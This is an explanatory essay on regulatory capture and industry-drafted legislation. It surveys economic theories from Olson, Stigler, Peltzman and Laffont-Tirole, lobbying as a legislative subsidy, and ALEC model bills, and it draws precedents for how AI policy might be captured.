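# Industry Authorship of Legislation and Regulatory Capture as Precedent for AI

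## When does an industry writing the law amount to capture?

Companies and trade associations in the United States often write first drafts of the laws that will govern them, and legislators often introduce those drafts. Social scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry, through its own actions, repeatedly turns law or regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Much outside drafting doesn't amount to capture, and the text of a bill won't show whether it does. Suppose a bill gives makers of home batteries ninety days to report a fire to the government. A legislator might get it from a battery company, a consumer group or the legislature's own drafting office, and courts would apply the same words the same way in each case. But the reasons for choosing ninety days could differ. The drafting office might have used the number a member requested, while the consumer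 group might have wanted ten days and guessed that ninety could pass. The company might have chosen ninety because it can sell off a defective batch in sixty days, before it has to report a fire.

### From draft to law to rule

Anyone can write a bill, but only a member of Congress, called its sponsor, can introduce it. Before introduction, the text usually passes through the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn a member's policy into statutory language. The bill then goes to one or more committees with authority over its subject, which can hold hearings, rewrite the bill or ignore it. A House committee that approves a bill normally issues a report explaining, section by section, how existing law would change (Office of Rep. Scalise, *Legislative Process*). Members can offer amendments in committee and on the floor. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and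 then the president has to sign it or two thirds of each chamber has to override a veto. Overrides rarely succeed (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*). *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) puts the share of bills that become law at about one in twenty.

Given those odds, a sensible sponsor tries to get the text into a bigger bill. In May 2013 Senator Al Franken introduced the Accelerated Learning Act as a separate bill. Within two weeks Senate Democrats had included it, almost word for word, in their proposal to renew the main federal schools law. There was nothing improper in that, but a clause that a company wrote can get into a large bill the same way. Critics on the left and the right complain that thousand-page bills contain favours for well-connected firms. A commentary on ProMarket, the University of Chicago's site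 on business and politics, adds that Congress has few regulatory experts of its own and might struggle to legislate in such detail even if the firms asking for favours gave no campaign money.

A statute seldom settles every detail. Congress might tell battery makers to report fires "promptly" and leave an agency to define the word. The agency does this through notice and comment, the procedure the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for most such rules. It publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before making the rule final. The final rule binds firms much as a statute does, and people who object to it can challenge it in court.

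Congressional committees sometimes borrow the method. In the autumn of 2012, thirty-two people died in a fungal meningitis outbreak caused by drugs that a single New England pharmacy had compounded, or mixed itself. Republican and Democratic staff of the Senate health committee met industry and other interested groups through the following spring, then posted a draft law online for comment before any senator had introduced it. Sitaraman calls this "legislative notice-and-comment".

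Outside drafting is lawful because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and sending a member a proposed bill is one way to petition. *Sources of Legislation*, a page on Congress's former public website, THOMAS, describes it that way. Outside drafting is also very common. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Bressman and Gluck 2014) surveyed 137 congressional drafters. According to Sitaraman, they attributed 34 percent of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and another 25 percent to the White House and the agencies. By their estimates, then, well over half of first drafts start outside Congress. These figures are staff impressions, not a count of bills. The industry share could also be a good deal lower than 34 percent, because "outside groups and policy experts" includes professors and charities. Nor is a first draft the final text, since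 Bressman and Gluck describe the Legislative Counsel's lawyers as the primary drafters of statutory text.

Sitaraman, a former senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, concludes that members of Congress are better described as decision-makers than as drafters. He notes that agencies and industry have at times agreed on a text between themselves and handed it to Congress for quick passage. He also reports that committee staff talk of "grabbing the pen", because the side that writes the first version sets the agenda for the bargaining that follows. A trade association that writes the first version would presumably gain the same advantage.

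### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss (2014) give the most careful definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies mostly of US federal agencies. They define capture as regulation, "in law or application", that an industry consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and action. This definition includes the law itself, whereas much of the older literature looked only at agencies. Capture that happens while the legislature writes the law is called statutory capture. Lodge (2014), reviewing the book in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, notes that it treats statutory and agency capture as different things that need different indicators. *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* goes further and calls the agency-centred picture naïve, because agencies mostly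 try to please, or at least appease, the congressional committees above them. Statutory capture is probably also harder to undo. Carpenter and Moss think that once a statute favours an industry, other forces will find it very hard to steer the agency back.

Lobbying can lead to capture, but it doesn't always. A firm can lobby and lose, or lobby for a rule that the public badly needs. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that whether a close relationship serves the public in a given case is an empirical question. Capture also differs from bribery, because most capture involves no crime. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect that outright purchase of regulators is the exception in the United States and that unspoken bargains over campaign money or a later job are far more typical. A single bribe for a single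 permit is corrupt, but it isn't capture in their sense because it isn't repeated.

Honest agreement is easily mistaken for capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers attributed the decision to established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air, and it became a textbook case of capture. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence for this account. Every major group with a stake, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

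Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into a three-part test. Someone who alleges capture should give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. For the battery bill, this might mean accident data showing that a ten-day deadline would prevent injuries at little cost, an earlier draft with that deadline, and a letter from the company asking for ninety days. That would still be evidence about only one clause in one bill, and a run of such clauses would be better evidence because the definition includes repetition.

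A lot of famous evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that such a commission would be more inclined to take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since, but as Carpenter and Moss observe, it is evidence of what one interested man predicted, not of what the commission later did. A century later, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with them. He inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but a rule can also survive through inertia, because American government has many veto points, or because the public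 likes it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, comes close to passing the test. Carpenter and Moss think it may be the best American case, but they still find proof of industry action elusive.

The law on compounded drugs is a more recent possible case of capture. Senators tried to tighten it in 2007, and Sitaraman attributes their failure to heavy industry lobbying. Five years later, people died in an outbreak linked to compounded drugs. The industry's action is clear enough, but the charge of capture still lacks an argument that the 2007 bill would have served the public better than the existing law. The outbreak makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, since a bad pharmacy can evade a stronger law too. "Shift" is also an awkward word for a case in which Congress left the law unchanged, although blocking a law can surely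 do as much harm as distorting one.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with AI policy experts about industry influence, counts missing regulation among the possible results of capture. It excludes outcomes that arise without industry influence, even if the industry benefits from them, a condition that casual accusations of capture tend to skip. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, became a byword for capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's study of the agency, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that industry influence was real but that some of the pull toward industry came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that may not have been compatible. That part of the pull may have been bad policy, but it was not capture by this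 definition because the oil companies did not bring it about.

The weakest point here is the concept of the public interest. Engstrom (2013) objects that people can present virtually any policy as serving it, which can easily leave talk of capture with little meaning. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible standards, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but decline to choose between them. They ask only that an account of the public interest be "defeasible", meaning that a critic could show it to be wrong. Carpenter, writing alone on ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as a more practical benchmark. By that standard, an agency that departs from its statute in the industry's favour may be captured.

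Using the statute as the standard for judging capture works tolerably well for agencies, but not for statutory capture, where the statute is itself under suspicion. Anyone who says that an industry bent a law needs a standard outside the law, and opponents will reply that elected representatives voted for it. Carpenter and Moss partly accept this reply. They think deregulation that comes through elections is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency starts by itself. Statutory cases do offer better evidence of authorship, because a bill exists in versions and anyone can compare an industry's draft with the enacted text.

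Intent is also hard to prove, because firms don't usually write down that they mean to hurt the public. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, but they prefer that error to false accusations, which they think are now far more common. This preference is more practical for scholars than for a legislator who has to vote next week.

### Strong and weak capture

Capture comes in degrees, and the degree ought to determine the remedy. Moss and Carpenter express this with three quantities: B is a regulation's benefits, K is its costs, and C is the loss from capture, through either lower benefits or higher costs. A regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff, which can be zero here. Capture is strong if B − K − C falls below that cutoff, and weak otherwise. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture wastes 25, the rule still produces a net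 gain of 15, so the capture is weak, and the public is worse off than it should be but better off than with no rule. If capture wastes 50, the rule produces a net loss of 10, so the capture is strong. A waste of 25 would also be strong capture if the rule's net benefit without capture were only 20.

Strong capture is a reason to scrap a regulation or start again, while weak capture is a reason to repair it. The economist George Stigler, whose theory of why governments serve the industries they regulate still dominates the subject, favored the more drastic response. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, though their evidence comes mainly from agencies and bears less on legislatures. For AI, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that laws aimed at particular technologies are prone to capture by the biggest firms, and that lawmakers should rely mostly on general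 law, such as the law of fraud and negligence. Weak capture would not justify that conclusion, which requires either strong capture or Dickinson's separate argument that legislators cannot foresee where a technology is going.

Deregulation may also be what the industry wanted. Stigler had in mind rules that keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture has been more common in recent decades. In corrosive capture, firms weaken the rules that bind them or the enforcement of those rules. One tool is preemption, where the law of a higher level of government overrides that of a lower one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and thrifts they supervised. Where corrosive capture is strong, new rules are likely to be a better remedy than deregulation.

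This calculation does not depend on who wrote the rule. Under the book's definition, a rule that serves only an industry's purposes is still only weakly captured if it leaves the public better off. Carpenter's ProMarket essay instead calls capture strong when industry in effect crafts and carries out the policy. The book's usage is better for judging bills that industry wrote because it separates authorship from harm.

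### The channels

Wei and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms by which industry influences policy, from campaign donations to the funding of academics. Most fall into five channels.

- Drafting and information: the industry supplies text, data and expertise that officials lack the time or knowledge to produce or check.
- Money: firms give to campaigns, pay lobbyists and fund the groups and researchers whom officials listen to.
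- Personal ties and careers: officials come to trust people they know, and some of them used to work for the industry or hope to.
- Framing: the industry shapes which problems officials notice and which solutions seem reasonable to them.
- Volume of participation: firms send more comments, letters and filings than officials can weigh or than opponents can match.

Private threats, such as a hint of a ruinous lawsuit, fit none of these well. Wei and colleagues exclude them from their analysis as less relevant to the United States.

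People ran the firms in every case above. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the business decisions, including political ones, regardless of who owns it.

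## Why would a government serve the industry it regulates?

In a democracy, the people who pay for a favour to an industry usually far outnumber the people who profit from it. Governments grant such favours anyway, usually without bribery or any other crime. Economists and political scientists have tried to explain why since the 1960s, and they disagree about how much an industry can expect to get and what would prevent capture.

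### Why five firms can beat ten million consumers

Suppose a bill would raise the price of a household product. The five firms that make it would gain $8 million each per year, or $40 million in total. Ten million consumers would lose $6 each per year, or $60 million in total. The bill would cause a net loss of $20 million a year, and well-informed voters would reject it in a referendum.

In a legislature the firms have a much better chance. Any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for a $2 million lobbying campaign alone. A consumer who studies the bill and writes to her representative spends an hour to save $6, and her letter almost certainly won't decide the outcome. If other people defeat the bill without her, she keeps the $6 anyway. The consumers could fund a $2 million campaign of their own for twenty cents each, but each does better by keeping the twenty cents and hoping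 the others pay. So the representative hears from the firms and hardly anyone else.

The economist Mancur Olson worked out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He showed that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. Most scholars had assumed they would, much as one person pursues a private interest. As a group grows, each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and a few members are less likely to gain enough to bear the cost themselves. Organising the whole group also costs more.

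Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to justify paying the whole cost alone. If the campaign cost $2 million, each of the five firms would gain that much. If it cost $12 million, no firm would pay alone, but any two could split the cost and still profit. The firms would then be an "intermediate" group, which may or may not manage to reach an agreement. The ten million consumers are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any one member has contributed.

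Even small groups tend to lobby less than would suit them. In an industry of five equal firms, a firm that spends an extra dollar to win the industry $3 gets only sixty cents of it, so it won't spend the dollar. Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders can't have. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson thought its political power was a by-product of those services. Consumers have nothing comparable. Olson's encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

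Trade associations fit the argument well because many are small. In the American metal products industry, 153 of 421 had fewer than twenty members. But Olson did not think that business as a whole dominated politics, because the business community is a latent group. About 5 percent of the National Association of Manufacturers' members supplied half its money, and some observers thought its support doomed a bill. Olson expected particular industries to win tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop welfare programmes and progressive taxation.

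### Regulation as something an industry buys

Olson explained who lobbies but said less about why a politician would oblige them. George Stigler took up that question in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he treated regulation as a product that industries demand and political parties supply. Industries want it because the state has a power to coerce people that firms lack. In return, they provide votes and resources such as campaign money.

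An industry might ask for cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, or government price-fixing. The drawback of cash is that newcomers will enter the industry to share it. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year or more, and suggested that the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to split it with every new refinery. Limits on entry avoid that problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938.

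Politicians supply these favours because of how people vote. Every few years, voters choose a representative who decides hundreds of questions, most of which the voters know little about. They can't vote on oil quotas separately. If the representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten have a reason to back a rival. The many people who mildly dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards don't form a coalition that could keep the representative in office.

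Stigler tested the theory on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where good roads could bear the weight, and where railroads carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed mainly on short hauls. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the expected effect, and together they accounted for about half of the variation in limits among the 48 states. An extra hundred miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher.

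The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but his own table gives road quality a t-value of 1.15 for these trucks, and significance usually requires about 2. Road quality is also weak evidence for the theory, because a legislature that cared only about the public would let heavier trucks onto better roads too. Texas and Louisiana provide more convincing evidence. Both states limited payloads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Road damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because a truck presumably does the same damage whichever stations it serves.

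In his other test, Stigler examined why states licensed some occupations earlier than others. A licence keeps competitors out, so the theory implies that occupations with more political power should have got licensing sooner. Stigler measured that power by an occupation's share of the state's workforce, a proxy for votes, and by the fraction of its members in large cities, where organising is easier. More than half of his estimates were not significant. When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities had a clear effect (a t-value of 4.00) and size had almost none (0.59). That's better evidence for Olson's point about organising than for the idea that politicians respond to the number of voters. Veterinarians got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where their customers were farmers with good reason to resist higher fees.

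Stigler admitted that the data were crude and claimed only "a modicum" of further support from comparing occupations. A critic writing on ProMarket adds that Stigler ran only the most basic regressions, didn't check whether the results held under a different method, and relied on two case studies, which are hardly a comprehensive account of regulation. The tests can't have persuaded many people on their own, and the theory became famous because it was simple and plausible.

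### How much the industry gets

Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), showed why a selfish politician would give even a powerful industry less than it wants, although Stigler's account can suggest otherwise. Suppose the politician sets a price p, and the industry's profit is π = f(p). Profit rises with the price up to the monopoly price, which a seller without competitors would choose, and falls beyond it.

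The politician wants as much political support as possible. Peltzman wrote support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls when the price rises, because consumers vote, so M_p, the effect of a small rise in price with profit held constant, is negative. Support rises with profit, because the industry rewards politicians who help it, so M_π, the effect of a small rise in profit with price held constant, is positive.

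A small price increase loses the politician −M_p in support from consumers. It also raises profit by f′(p), which brings in M_π f′(p) in support from the industry. The politician does best where the loss and the gain are equal:

−M_p = M_π f′(p)

The left side and M_π are both positive, so f′(p) must be positive too. But f′(p) is zero at the monopoly price, because profit peaks there. The politician's price must therefore be lower than the monopoly price.

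Suppose a unit costs $20 to make and firms can sell 100 − p units at price p. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p), which peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60. Say that each dollar of profit adds one unit of support and each dollar on the price removes 20. Since f′(p) = 120 − 2p, the condition becomes 20 = 120 − 2p, and the price is $50. The industry still makes $1,500. Profit hardly changes near its peak, so a politician can lower the price a little from there and lose almost no industry support. If consumers were angrier and each dollar on the price removed 60 units of support, the price would be $30 and profit would fall to $700.

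A price below the monopoly level is therefore weak evidence that an industry has no influence over its regulator. In the example, competition would bring the price down to $20, so the firms are doing very well at $50. Peltzman also concluded that politicians have most to gain from regulating industries that, without regulation, would be close to perfect competition or to monopoly. A small price rise brings producers a lot of profit in a competitive industry, and a small price cut costs them very little in a monopolistic one.

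Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) looks instead at groups that spend money against each other. A group's influence depends on its own spending, its rivals' spending and how well it gets its members to contribute. Becker argued that waste should limit what the winners can take. In the example of the five firms, consumers lose $1.50 for every dollar the firms gain. If a different bill gave the firms the same $40 million but cost consumers only $42 million, consumers would have less reason to resist it, so the less wasteful favour should win more often. But waste limits the firms only if consumers can apply some pressure, and ten million people with $6 each at stake mostly can't.

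### When the agency knows more than Congress

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker mostly treated government as a single decision-maker. In practice, Congress relies on agencies for information about firms that it can't easily get itself. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a theory of capture around that reliance in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a firm knows its own costs, the agency sometimes discovers them, and Congress uses the agency's report to decide how to pay the firm. The agency can't fabricate evidence, but it can hide evidence by claiming to have found nothing.

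A hypothetical power company can do a job for $80 million, but Congress thinks it might cost $100 million. If the agency that regulates the company reports the true cost, Congress pays $80 million. If the agency keeps quiet, Congress pays $100 million to be sure of getting the job done, and the company keeps the extra $20 million. The company would therefore pay up to $20 million for the agency's silence.

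Secrecy makes a bribe worth less to officials than it costs the company. The company can't safely hand over cash, so it offers favours or the prospect of a job, and it might have to spend $2 to give officials something they value at $1. If their silence is worth $20 million to the company, the most it can offer is then worth $10 million to them. In general, if silence is worth G to the company, and each dollar of value to officials costs the company 1 + λ dollars, the largest possible bribe is worth G/(1 + λ) to the officials. Congress can outbid the company by paying the agency at least that much for an honest report, or it can reduce G.

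Laffont and Tirole found that it makes sense to reduce what a firm can gain from a friendly agency. Congress could reimburse most of the firm's actual costs and let it keep only a little of any saving, which economists call a low-powered incentive scheme. If the power company could keep only a quarter of the $20 million, its silence money would be worth at most $2.5 million to officials. But the company would then have less reason to cut its costs. Some apparently clumsy regulation may exist because a cleverer scheme would make a friendly agency too valuable to firms.

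They also found that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation than when it wants efficient regulation, measuring inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's argument that waste weakens the political influence of the groups that benefit from a policy. A firm that profits when Congress is uninformed only needs the agency to withhold what it knows.

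*The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a companion paper with nearly the same title, considers two other ways to limit the damage, narrower mandates for agencies and hearings at which watchdog groups can challenge a proposed rule. Which mandate is better depends on how much collusion would cost and how effective the watchdogs are. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows that a firm may prefer promising regulators a well-paid job later to paying them secretly. Regulators can see the firm hiring former officials, so they can trust it to reward lenient ones.

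### Free labour for legislators who already agree

A lobbyist who gives a draft bill to a friendly senator doesn't fit these models very well. The senator might not be selling or hiding anything, and probably already wanted a bill of that kind. Political scientists had noticed for decades that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who agree with them. That would make little sense if lobbyists were buying votes or trying to persuade people, because they already have these legislators' votes.

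The sums of money are also puzzlingly small. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, cite a careful study of votes on farm bills that found farm groups bought votes by raising their contributions by about $180 during the 1985 debate and $130 during the 1990 one. They remark that legislators were practically giving their votes away at those prices. Legislators also give plenty of access to research groups with no campaign money to offer.

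Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists provide a legislative subsidy, meaning free research, drafting and political intelligence for legislators who share their aims. A legislator cares about more issues than she has time to work on, and she can't make progress on any of them without that work. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and has time to spare. The lobbyist's help lets the legislator do more to achieve her goals without changing what they are.

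Suppose a senator's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 20 on farming and 80 on everything else. If a farm lobbyist writes a speech that would have taken the staff ten hours, the senator can spend those hours on anything, and if her priorities haven't changed, only two go to farming. The lobbyist gets more from help that works like a matching grant, where he contributes an hour for every hour the office spends on farming. The office's 20 hours then produce 40 hours of work. The senator may decide that farming is now such a good use of time that she should move ten more staff hours to it. Farming then gets 60 hours of work, and everything else drops from 80 hours to 70.

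A draft bill is a subsidy of this second kind, since it saves weeks of work but is useless until a legislator sponsors it and gathers votes. The theory therefore implies that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, particularly those who run committees, and leave their opponents alone. It also implies that charities and research groups can have influence without money for campaigns if they can afford the staff.

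If Hall and Deardorff's theory is right, capture is harder to recognise because everyone involved may be sincere. The senator votes as she would have voted anyway, yet over many years Congress does much more work on the problems of industries that can pay for lobbyists. Hall and Deardorff assume that legislators can tell what a group wants, since most groups state their positions publicly and getting caught lying ends a lobbyist's career. That assumption is reasonable for a bill's overall aim, but less reasonable for detailed provisions that a busy office has no time to check. A senator who sincerely wants a battery safety law may not notice that the reporting deadline suits the manufacturer.

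### Laws that industries fought and lost

Congress passed a national law setting compulsory car safety standards in 1966, even though Olson's reasoning suggests that the American car industry would defeat it. A handful of manufacturers faced large costs, while the benefits were spread in small amounts among everyone who rode in a car. Congress had also tightened the law on new medicines in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, and it passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970.

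In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted cases by who benefits and who bears the burden. He used the term client politics for cases where a few benefit at the expense of many, which covers the five-firm bill and most of Stigler's examples. Car safety was a case of entrepreneurial politics, where many benefit and the burden falls on a few. Such laws need someone to act for the public without being paid by it, perhaps out of conviction or ambition. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, did this for car safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and the resulting scandal helped him. A scandal gets the attention of millions of people at once, so nobody has to organise them first.

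Peltzman later accepted part of this criticism. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes him as writing that capture seems to fit trucking and occupational licensing, but that cases it could not easily explain soon appeared, perhaps most prominently environmental regulation. The blog suggests that capture is less likely where government regulates health, safety or pollution than where it sets prices and controls entry. Even there, industries could lose their influence over policy. Congress removed most controls on airline fares and routes in 1978 and loosened those on trucking in 1980, although most airlines and the main trucking association opposed the changes.

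Peltzman's equation fits all of this if we assume that public anger made −M_p larger. But if the industry's loss is the only evidence of that anger, the equation can be made to fit any result after the fact. Wilson's cases are better evidence about when an industry's advantage is greatest, which is when few outsiders are paying attention. Attention also tends to fade after a law passes, while the firms still have to deal with the agency that applies it.

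### Less regulation or better regulation?

Stigler thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads. This was advice about how to design a regulator, but many of his followers drew the simpler lesson that government should regulate less. An essay in a collection that ProMarket (2022) published for the article's fiftieth anniversary credits Stigler with keeping the twentieth century from ending as "the century of regulation". The essay's own figures don't obviously support this, since they show the number of federal agencies rising from 10 in the 1900s to 117 in 2019, and their employees from 15,000 to 1.4 million. Controls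 on prices and entry did shrink, but other kinds of regulation grew.

The argument has reappeared in debates about AI. Dickinson cites Olson and Stigler to argue against laws written specifically for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues, partly on grounds of political economy, that a central government regulator would be a poor choice for the most advanced systems. Ball proposes that government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In return for meeting a higher standard of care, those developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

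It isn't clear that private certification would reduce capture. Ball notes that only a few firms build frontier systems, and by Olson's reasoning such a small group can organise easily. Certifiers competing for those firms' business would have a reason to be lenient, and protection from lawsuits is the sort of favour an industry might lobby for anyway. Ball foresees a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards, with government overseeing the certifiers, but the firms would then have a strong interest in influencing the overseers.

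Carpenter and Moss draw the opposite conclusion from the risk of capture. They suspect that most capture is weak, and that weak capture calls for repairs. Much of the later theory supports them. In Peltzman's model the politician gives consumers something, and Laffont and Tirole describe institutions that make collusion less profitable. If Hall and Deardorff are right, more staff for legislators should also help, because a lobbyist's free labour is less useful to an office that can do its own research. Stigler's followers could fairly reply that the politicians who supplied the favours would also have to make the repairs.

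Firms can also use the charge of capture to block regulation. A company that doesn't want a new rule can warn that its larger rivals will write the rule for themselves, which will appeal most to people who already distrust big companies. Some writers on AI policy call this reverse regulatory capture. Blocking a rule can also be a form of capture, so they recommend being as suspicious of companies that lobby against a rule as of companies that lobby for one. The company's warning could still be correct, so its motives are a reason to ask for evidence of what its rivals have done.

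## Which legislatures pass bills written by business groups?

If lobbyists influence law mainly by doing free work for legislators who already agree with them, business groups should succeed most often in legislatures that can do little work of their own. The fifty American states offer a way to check this because they differ widely in what political scientists call legislative professionalism, the amount of pay, staff and session time a legislature gives its members. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) reports that in 2010 California paid its legislators more than any other state and spent the most on staff per member, while New Mexico paid no salary and New Hampshire spent the least on staff.

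State legislatures also receive many of the same proposals because outside groups circulate model bills, which are ready-made texts for legislators to introduce. The best-known of these groups is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

### How ALEC works

Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973 to bring companies together with state legislators. When Hertel-Fernandez published the main study of the group, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), about 2,000 legislators belonged, roughly a third of all state legislators. Most were Republicans. Several hundred companies also belonged, along with conservative think tanks and foundations. Legislators paid $50 a year and companies paid $7,000 to $25,000, so most of the money came from companies. By 2019 a company's dues started at $12,000 and a place on a task force cost another $5,000, according to the Center for Public Integrity,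 a nonprofit newsroom.

ALEC drafts bills in task forces, where companies and legislators work together on a subject such as civil justice. A battery maker that wanted ninety days to report fires could join the relevant task force and propose a bill written by its own lawyers. If the task force and then ALEC's board voted for the bill, ALEC would publish it for member legislators to introduce in their home states. An ALEC policy director has said that outside companies, attorneys and legislative counsels write most of the bills.

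An official ALEC bill needs the consent of both legislators and companies. ALEC tells critics that legislators have the final say, and its *Essential Policy Solutions for 2025* (2024) points out that the board consists of state legislators. But companies can stop a bill earlier. The New York Times reported, based on meeting minutes, that company members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators on a task force preferred.

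The task forces also get around a problem Olson identified, that business as a whole is hard to organise. National business associations tend to settle for positions that offend none of their members, while an ALEC task force only has to satisfy the firms that care about its subject. Private prison companies sat on the criminal justice task force and promoted mandatory minimum sentences through it. Online education companies drafted a bill requiring pupils to take online courses, and the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to spread a bill that would stop cities from requiring paid sick leave.

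ALEC gives legislators more than draft bills. In the early 1990s it boasted of answering 100 to 200 research requests from them each month, often within hours. It also supplies witnesses for hearings, trains newly elected members and holds conferences where legislators meet lobbyists and allies from other states, often with companies paying for the trip. One corporate member said he wanted things to be nice "for these guys who make 24,000 dollars a year". ALEC gives no campaign money, except for a period in the 1980s, so it is useful for studying what free work and some hospitality can achieve without donations. Pluribus News' *ALEC unveils model bills for 2025* counted more than 100 new model bills and resolutions. ALEC's 2026 toolkit on AI contained seven model policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy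 Toolkit* (2026).

### Where ALEC's bills became law in 1995

Hertel-Fernandez found an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 in an archive of tobacco company documents. It listed the ALEC bills each state had enacted that year, 231 in all. Virginia enacted 21, while the median state enacted three. He compared these totals with a survey from the same year in which state legislators reported how they spent their time and which groups supported them most strongly.

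He measured legislative resources in three ways: how much time legislators spent on policy compared with campaigning and helping constituents, how much the state spent per legislator, and an index of professionalism. He measured ideology with an existing index of how liberal each state's government was. The analysis covered 49 states, because Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.

States with fewer resources, by any of the three measures, enacted more ALEC bills. With ideology and business support held constant, the model predicted 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two in the state where they spent the most. It predicted eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. A legislature one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between a state and the average) more professional than average would enact nearly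 two fewer ALEC laws.

Legislators introduced the most ALEC bills in Illinois, California, Hawaii and New York, but only Illinois was also among the five states that enacted the most. California and Illinois have professional legislatures. A well-staffed legislature may do more to keep ALEC's bills from passing than from being introduced, although a majority that disliked ALEC's aims would have the same effect.

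The second dataset covers 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Hertel-Fernandez traced who had introduced or sponsored the bills on the scorecard and took each legislator's ideology from an existing dataset. To measure resources, he counted the committees each legislator chaired or vice-chaired, because committees usually have more staff than individual members. On average, 15 percent of a legislator's bills matched an ALEC model, but the median was only 3 percent, so a minority must have relied on ALEC heavily. His statistical model predicted a share of 17 percent for legislators with no committee post and 7 percent for those with three or more. Ideology mattered more than party. Going from the most liberal legislator to the most conservative added 22 percentage points to the predicted share, while being a Republican added seven. About 36 percent of non-Republican legislators had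 introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

These comparisons are between legislators in the same state, so differences between states such as Texas and Vermont can't explain the results. But committee posts are an imperfect measure of resources, because committee leaders also have more experience and may sponsor a wider range of bills. Another political scientist, Mary Kroeger, found that legislators who introduce ALEC bills have more experience and resources rather than less, as LSE (2015) reports.

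Hertel-Fernandez also argues that scarce resources matter most where legislators are conservative. His model predicts a gap of eleven bills between the least and most professional legislatures in the most conservative state, but only three in the most liberal. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model multiplies effects instead of adding them. If scarce resources tripled the number of ALEC laws everywhere, a liberal state might go from one to three and a conservative state from four to twelve. The gap would be wider in the conservative state even though the proportional effect was the same. The coefficient that tests whether the proportional effect varies with ideology is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.049, which is no evidence that it does. The equivalent estimate for individual legislators is also too imprecise to provide much evidence.

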